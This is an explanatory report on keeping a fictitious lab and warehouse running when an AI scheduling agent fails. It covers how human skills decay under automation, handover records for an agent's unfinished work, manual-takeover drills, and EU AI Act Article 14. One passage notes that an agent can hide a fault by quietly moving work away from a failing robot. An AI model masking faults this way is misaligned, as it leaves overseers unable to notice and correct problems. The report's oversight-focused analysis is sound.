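|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 35 |
| 500 orders a day by hand | 5,000 | 25 |
| An outage of five days | 3,500 | 17.5 |
| Capacity of 1,400 a day afterwards | 7,000 | 17.5 |

In this case, extra capacity after the restart helps as much as halving the outage, so a company could arrange in advance to borrow workers or a second warehouse for the recovery. Borrowed workers would be more useful then, because they could follow instructions from the computers, than during the outage, when they would not know the products or the paper forms.

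Somebody also has to enter the 3,000 orders that staff completed by hand into the restored system, or its stock figures will be wrong. At three minutes each, that takes 150 hours. Skipping this step would speed up the restart, but the scheduling agent would then plan with stock that has already left the building.

If the warehouse works strictly in the order of arrival, the longest wait for any one order is seven days, not 35, and it falls on an order placed at the end of the third day. A seven-day delay is a nuisance for beer, but if the product were cells that had to reach a patient within three days of leaving the laboratory, most of the orders in the queue would be useless by the time staff reached them. The warehouse should therefore sort its paper orders by deadline, and the company should stop making product it cannot ship.

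### Cells cannot wait in a queue

The backlog calculation assumes that staff can do the missed work later. They can deliver an order a week late, but they cannot revive a culture that has died after a week without feeding.

Suppose the fictitious laboratory has 800 culture plates that need fresh liquid every two days, so its robots feed 400 a day. Technicians can feed 120 a day by hand, which is 30% of the normal rate, the same share as in the warehouse. At that rate, they can keep only 240 plates alive. If they tried to treat all 800 equally, each plate would get fresh liquid about once a week, and they might lose nearly all of them. The calculation would give a backlog of 2,800 feedings after ten days, but it doesn't account for plates dying.

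A list of what to save first therefore matters more in the laboratory than in the warehouse, and staff need it on the first day. They can also reduce the work by feeding some cells less often. If some of the cells tolerate three days between feedings, the same technicians could maintain up to 360 of those plates. Scientists could freeze samples of other cell lines and discard the plates, although freezing requires skilled people when they are scarcest. A company that already keeps frozen backups of its irreplaceable lines can let most of the plates die and lose weeks of work instead of years.

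A robot-only enclosure could lower the number further. Suppose the plates are in an automated store that identifies them by barcode, and the database that links each barcode to a position is unavailable. If a technician needs three minutes to find each plate, finding 120 takes six hours a day, not including the time to feed the cells. If a printed map of the store cuts the search to half a minute per plate, finding them takes one hour. Every search also lets warm, humid air out of the store and disturbs other plates, so technicians should collect a whole tray at a time.

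The company can make manual operation easier when it buys the equipment. It could ask for a door that opens by hand without power, trays that a person can lift, and labels that a person can read. It could also put the few dozen plates of irreplaceable cultures in an ordinary incubator that a robot can load and a technician can reach from the front. This might slow the robot slightly on every normal day, but protecting those cultures justifies the delay.

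## Can staff still take over after AI has run the equipment for years?

Front access to an incubator helps technicians only if they still know how to look after the cells inside. At the fictitious site, an agent may have planned the feeding and robots may have done it for five years before an emergency puts a person in charge. Agents have not run laboratory equipment long enough to show what happens then, so the best evidence comes from older automation in cockpits, nuclear control rooms and hospitals.

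### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when something has gone wrong.
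2. Skills decay without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too.
3. Taking over requires a picture of what the process is doing now. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture, but someone who responds to an alarm has no time to do so.
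4. People are bad at watching for rare faults. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.
5. The first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from their manual years, which their successors never had.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. When they have to step in, something is probably wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual.

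The first premise is true of any site that relies on its staff as the fallback. Researchers have tested the second, third and fourth, and a site can check the fifth against its own staff list.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with the automation on and with parts of it off. A second pilot followed their orders but gave no advice. The pilots being tested averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in aircraft with a navigation computer.

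The pilots could still steer by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off. Their navigation was much worse, and only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles when locating the point where a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight.

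The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the system that normally warns of them. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong when one altimeter lagged, but 12 of the 16 strayed from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had another working altimeter. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the others.

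An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This fits Bainbridge's premise about attention, but it is only a correlation among 16 people.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused the weaknesses. Disuse is a likely cause, because a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite found the same split between hand control and mental skills in pilots who had not flown at all for four months.

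*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and reports that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Casner and colleagues' more reassuring result on hand control is compatible with this, because they ignored altitude errors of less than 300 feet and could have missed a modest loss of precision.

This suggests that a laboratory technician who once pipetted well will probably still manage after a few years. Working out which cultures to feed first, or realising that a thermometer is wrong, may be harder. Technicians may also lose more skill than pilots, who have regular refresher training. *What should I do now?*, a study of such training, says the chemical industry has no comparable standard.

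### Forgetting a start-up procedure in two weeks

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured forgetting in a task closer to plant work. They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant, which took at least 13 steps, each in the right order and at the right time. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about 30 minutes. In the third week, all of them tried the start-up again without help.

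Each student learned one of three versions of the task. The table shows the average output in litres on the first attempt in week three.

| Version of the task | No refresher | Practice with the manual | One test run | Exercises about the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 83 | 207 | 135 | 113 |
| Last steps depend on a temperature | 19 | 106 | 160 | 1 |
| Two sequences at once | 44 | 294 | 159 | 157 |

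The students without a refresher had produced 337, 396 and 490 litres in week one. Comparing their later output with those figures exaggerates the decline, because the week-one figures use each student's best of four attempts, while the later ones come from a single attempt. Comparing the groups within week three avoids this problem. The refreshers clearly helped in the first and third versions, but in the second the overall difference in output could be due to chance.

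These students had only two hours of training, so they probably forgot faster than an experienced technician would. A real plant would also have a written procedure to follow. But the students had only two weeks to forget, not five years. Running the procedure generally preserved more of what they had learned than answering questions about it, so an annual quiz is a poor substitute for practice.

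### Knowing what the process is doing

Even a skilled operator can fail if they don't know the current state of the equipment. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, performance dropped further and people knew less about what was happening. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They acknowledge that the analysis lacked studies of professionals in complex, realistic settings.

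Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a valve, while the automation that helped crews carry out procedures kept working. They add that the awareness test asked which readings mattered, not what they were, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The objection about the valve is the strongest, because the study tested how well crews cope with a broken plant when their automation works, and a laboratory needs to know how its staff would cope without the agent.

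Tao (2021) also studied nuclear emergency procedures and found that a high level of automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered awareness. If that is typical, a site could have excellent results for years and discover the loss of awareness only when the automation stopped.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing staff more of what the automation was doing helped when it controlled single components. They could not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedural steps, and they urge caution about extending the idea to automation that acts like an agent. A scheduling agent is much closer to that last kind, so a screen listing its every step may do little for the people watching it.

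### Endoscopists with and without AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

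In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

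The AI may not have caused the decline, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was only 25.3%, which could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, although chance could also explain it.

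*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports no such decline. It covered 4,712 patients over three years at one centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. The detection rate without AI held steady, and doctors who were good at detection before AI was introduced maintained a higher rate. This study was longer and larger, but a single centre may have unusual staff or habits. It remains unclear whether AI makes endoscopists worse.

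The closest laboratory equivalent is checking cells under a microscope for contamination after software has flagged the bad plates for years. Neither study provides much evidence about emergencies, because the doctors knew in advance they would be working without AI.

### Four reasons a takeover can fail

More training would help with only some of the reasons why a technician might fail to replace the agent.

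| Reason | Example | How to check | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | A technician contaminates the plates while feeding them | Have staff feed spare plates by hand | Practice |
| Lost awareness | A technician feeds plates that the robot fed an hour ago | Hide the screen and ask what is in progress | A handover record |
| Over-trust | A technician sees cloudy liquid but accepts the agent's report that the culture is healthy | Put a visible error in a test report | Readings that do not come from the agent |
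| No staff | Nobody on the night shift has ever fed cells by hand | Count names on the rota | Hiring, or a contract with another laboratory |

Over-trust is hard to correct partly because good automation hides faults. Bainbridge noted that a controller can compensate for a fault until it can't compensate any further. Suppose an incubator's door seal leaks a little more each week. The PLC raises the heater from 30% to 95% power, and the screen still shows 37 °C. Once the heater reaches full power, the temperature falls, and a technician has to take over an incubator that has been failing for weeks. An agent can similarly hide a fault by moving work away from a robot that drops plates. Alarms on the heater's power and on the number of jobs the agent has moved would reveal both problems earlier.

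The loss of staff is the easiest to predict. Suppose ten technicians can feed cells by hand when the agent arrives, 15% of them leave each year, and their replacements never learn. After five years the number left is

$$10 \times 0.85^5 \approx 4.4.$$

The site needs ten technicians to keep two on duty around the clock, so it could no longer staff even one post around the clock with people who know the work. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive described a similar loss of expertise when people who had run pipelines by hand retired.

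### An agent's unfinished work

A technician who takes over from a colleague can ask what is still in progress, but one who takes over from an agent may find it offline or have reason to distrust its answers. The site's local record therefore has to show unfinished steps as well as where the cells are and when they were last fed.

The most dangerous entries are steps that the agent has ordered but the equipment has not confirmed. Suppose the agent told a robot to add 0.5 ml of a drug to each of 12 plates, and the robot stopped partway. Repeating the order would give some plates a double dose, while skipping it would leave others with none. The drug bottle held 20 ml before the job and now holds 15.5 ml, so nine plates received the drug. If the robot always works from left to right, the technician also knows which nine. Otherwise the technician may be unable to tell which plates were treated,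 and the whole experiment may be lost even though the cells are healthy.

A useful record for one plate could look like this:

| Entry | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and place | Plate 417, incubator 3, second shelf | Searching with the door open |
| Last confirmed step | Old liquid removed at 14:05 | Removing it again |
| Ordered but not confirmed | Drug, 0.5 ml, at 14:07 | A double dose |
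| Next step and deadline | New liquid by 14:20 | Letting the cells dry out |
| Purpose | Tests the drug without added nutrients | Adding nutrients to help the cells |
| Commitments elsewhere | None | A truck that arrives for nothing |

The production line and the warehouse need different entries. For a half-filled batch, staff need to know which vials are full and how long the product has been out of the cold. For an order, they need to know whether it is only reserved or already picked, labelled or on the truck. Product that the agent has reserved but nobody has picked is still on the shelf, so the shelf can look fuller than the stock figures, and a technician who goes by the shelf may promise the same product twice.

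The equipment's own software or the command gateway should record each confirmed step as it happens. The agent can supply the purpose, since no sensor records it. If staff suspect the agent, they can still use the confirmed steps but should hold its planned steps until a scientist has checked them.

The record should also list the most urgent work first. If 60 jobs are open and each takes two minutes to check, the technician needs two hours to check them all. If only eight cannot wait, checking those takes 16 minutes. That is about as long as Bainbridge's operators spent getting a feel for the plant, but still too long for a fault with a short process safety time.

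### Remedies and what they cost

The costs below are rough assumptions for the fictitious laboratory with ten technicians.

| Remedy | Staff time per year | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day of manual work per technician each month | 480 hours | Practice raised the students' output from 83 to 207 litres in the simplest task |
| Four unannounced drills, each with five people for three hours | 60 hours | None in these studies |
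| Alternating days with and without the agent | Depends on how much planning people do | Mixed results among endoscopists |
| Ten minutes a day to check the handover record | About 60 hours | None for the record itself |
| One hour a week to update a fixed timetable | 52 hours | None in these studies |

**Scheduled manual work** has the best evidence. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. The 480 hours equal 12 weeks of one person's work, which is a lot for a small laboratory. The pilots' results suggest spending much of that time on planning and finding faults, because a technician who feeds 20 plates from a list the agent prepared is practising the hands-on skills that people forget most slowly.

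Unannounced drills can show whether the night shift knows where the paper procedure is. Scheduled drills may not, because people read the procedure the day before. Staff can practice with spare plates and dyed water so that mistakes do little harm. The simulated faults should also vary. Casner and colleagues suspect that airline practice did not help because it covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge likewise recommended teaching general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

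A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff can still take over. If a team passes ten in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at that rate, the chance of ten passes is about 5%). At four drills a year, ten drills take two and a half years.

Alternating control between staff and the agent may not be enough on its own to preserve skill. Both groups of endoscopists worked partly with AI and partly without it, yet unaided detection fell in one group and not in the other. A site that tries alternation should measure how well staff perform on the days without the agent.

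**Conventional automation** gives people time only until the stored timetable runs out. Somebody then has to write a new one, and the agent has taken over that planning. Once or twice a year, technicians could write the next three days' timetable themselves and compare it with the agent's. This would take a few hours and put no cells at risk.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to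 people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers AI intended as a safety component in running digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This probably includes software that monitors water pressure to protect a supply network. An agent that schedules cell cultures probably falls outside this category, although it could be high-risk for another reason.

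These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

Article 14 sets no maximum takeover time, prescribes no drills, and does not require a site to show that its staff can run the process without the AI. Developers must assess the necessary oversight measures in their technical documentation, but they can do that without testing whether the night shift at a particular waterworks could take over. The article concerns control over the AI system, and a site could have a working stop button but no one who can feed the cell cultures after the AI is stopped. A regulator might still argue that oversight is not effective if nobody can act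 on a warning.

A buyer can ask for a contract that requires proof that staff can take over. The acceptance test could require the site's own staff to do so in the middle of a working day, with the agent off and the supplier's engineers out of the room. Repeating the test every year would show whether the staff were losing the ability.
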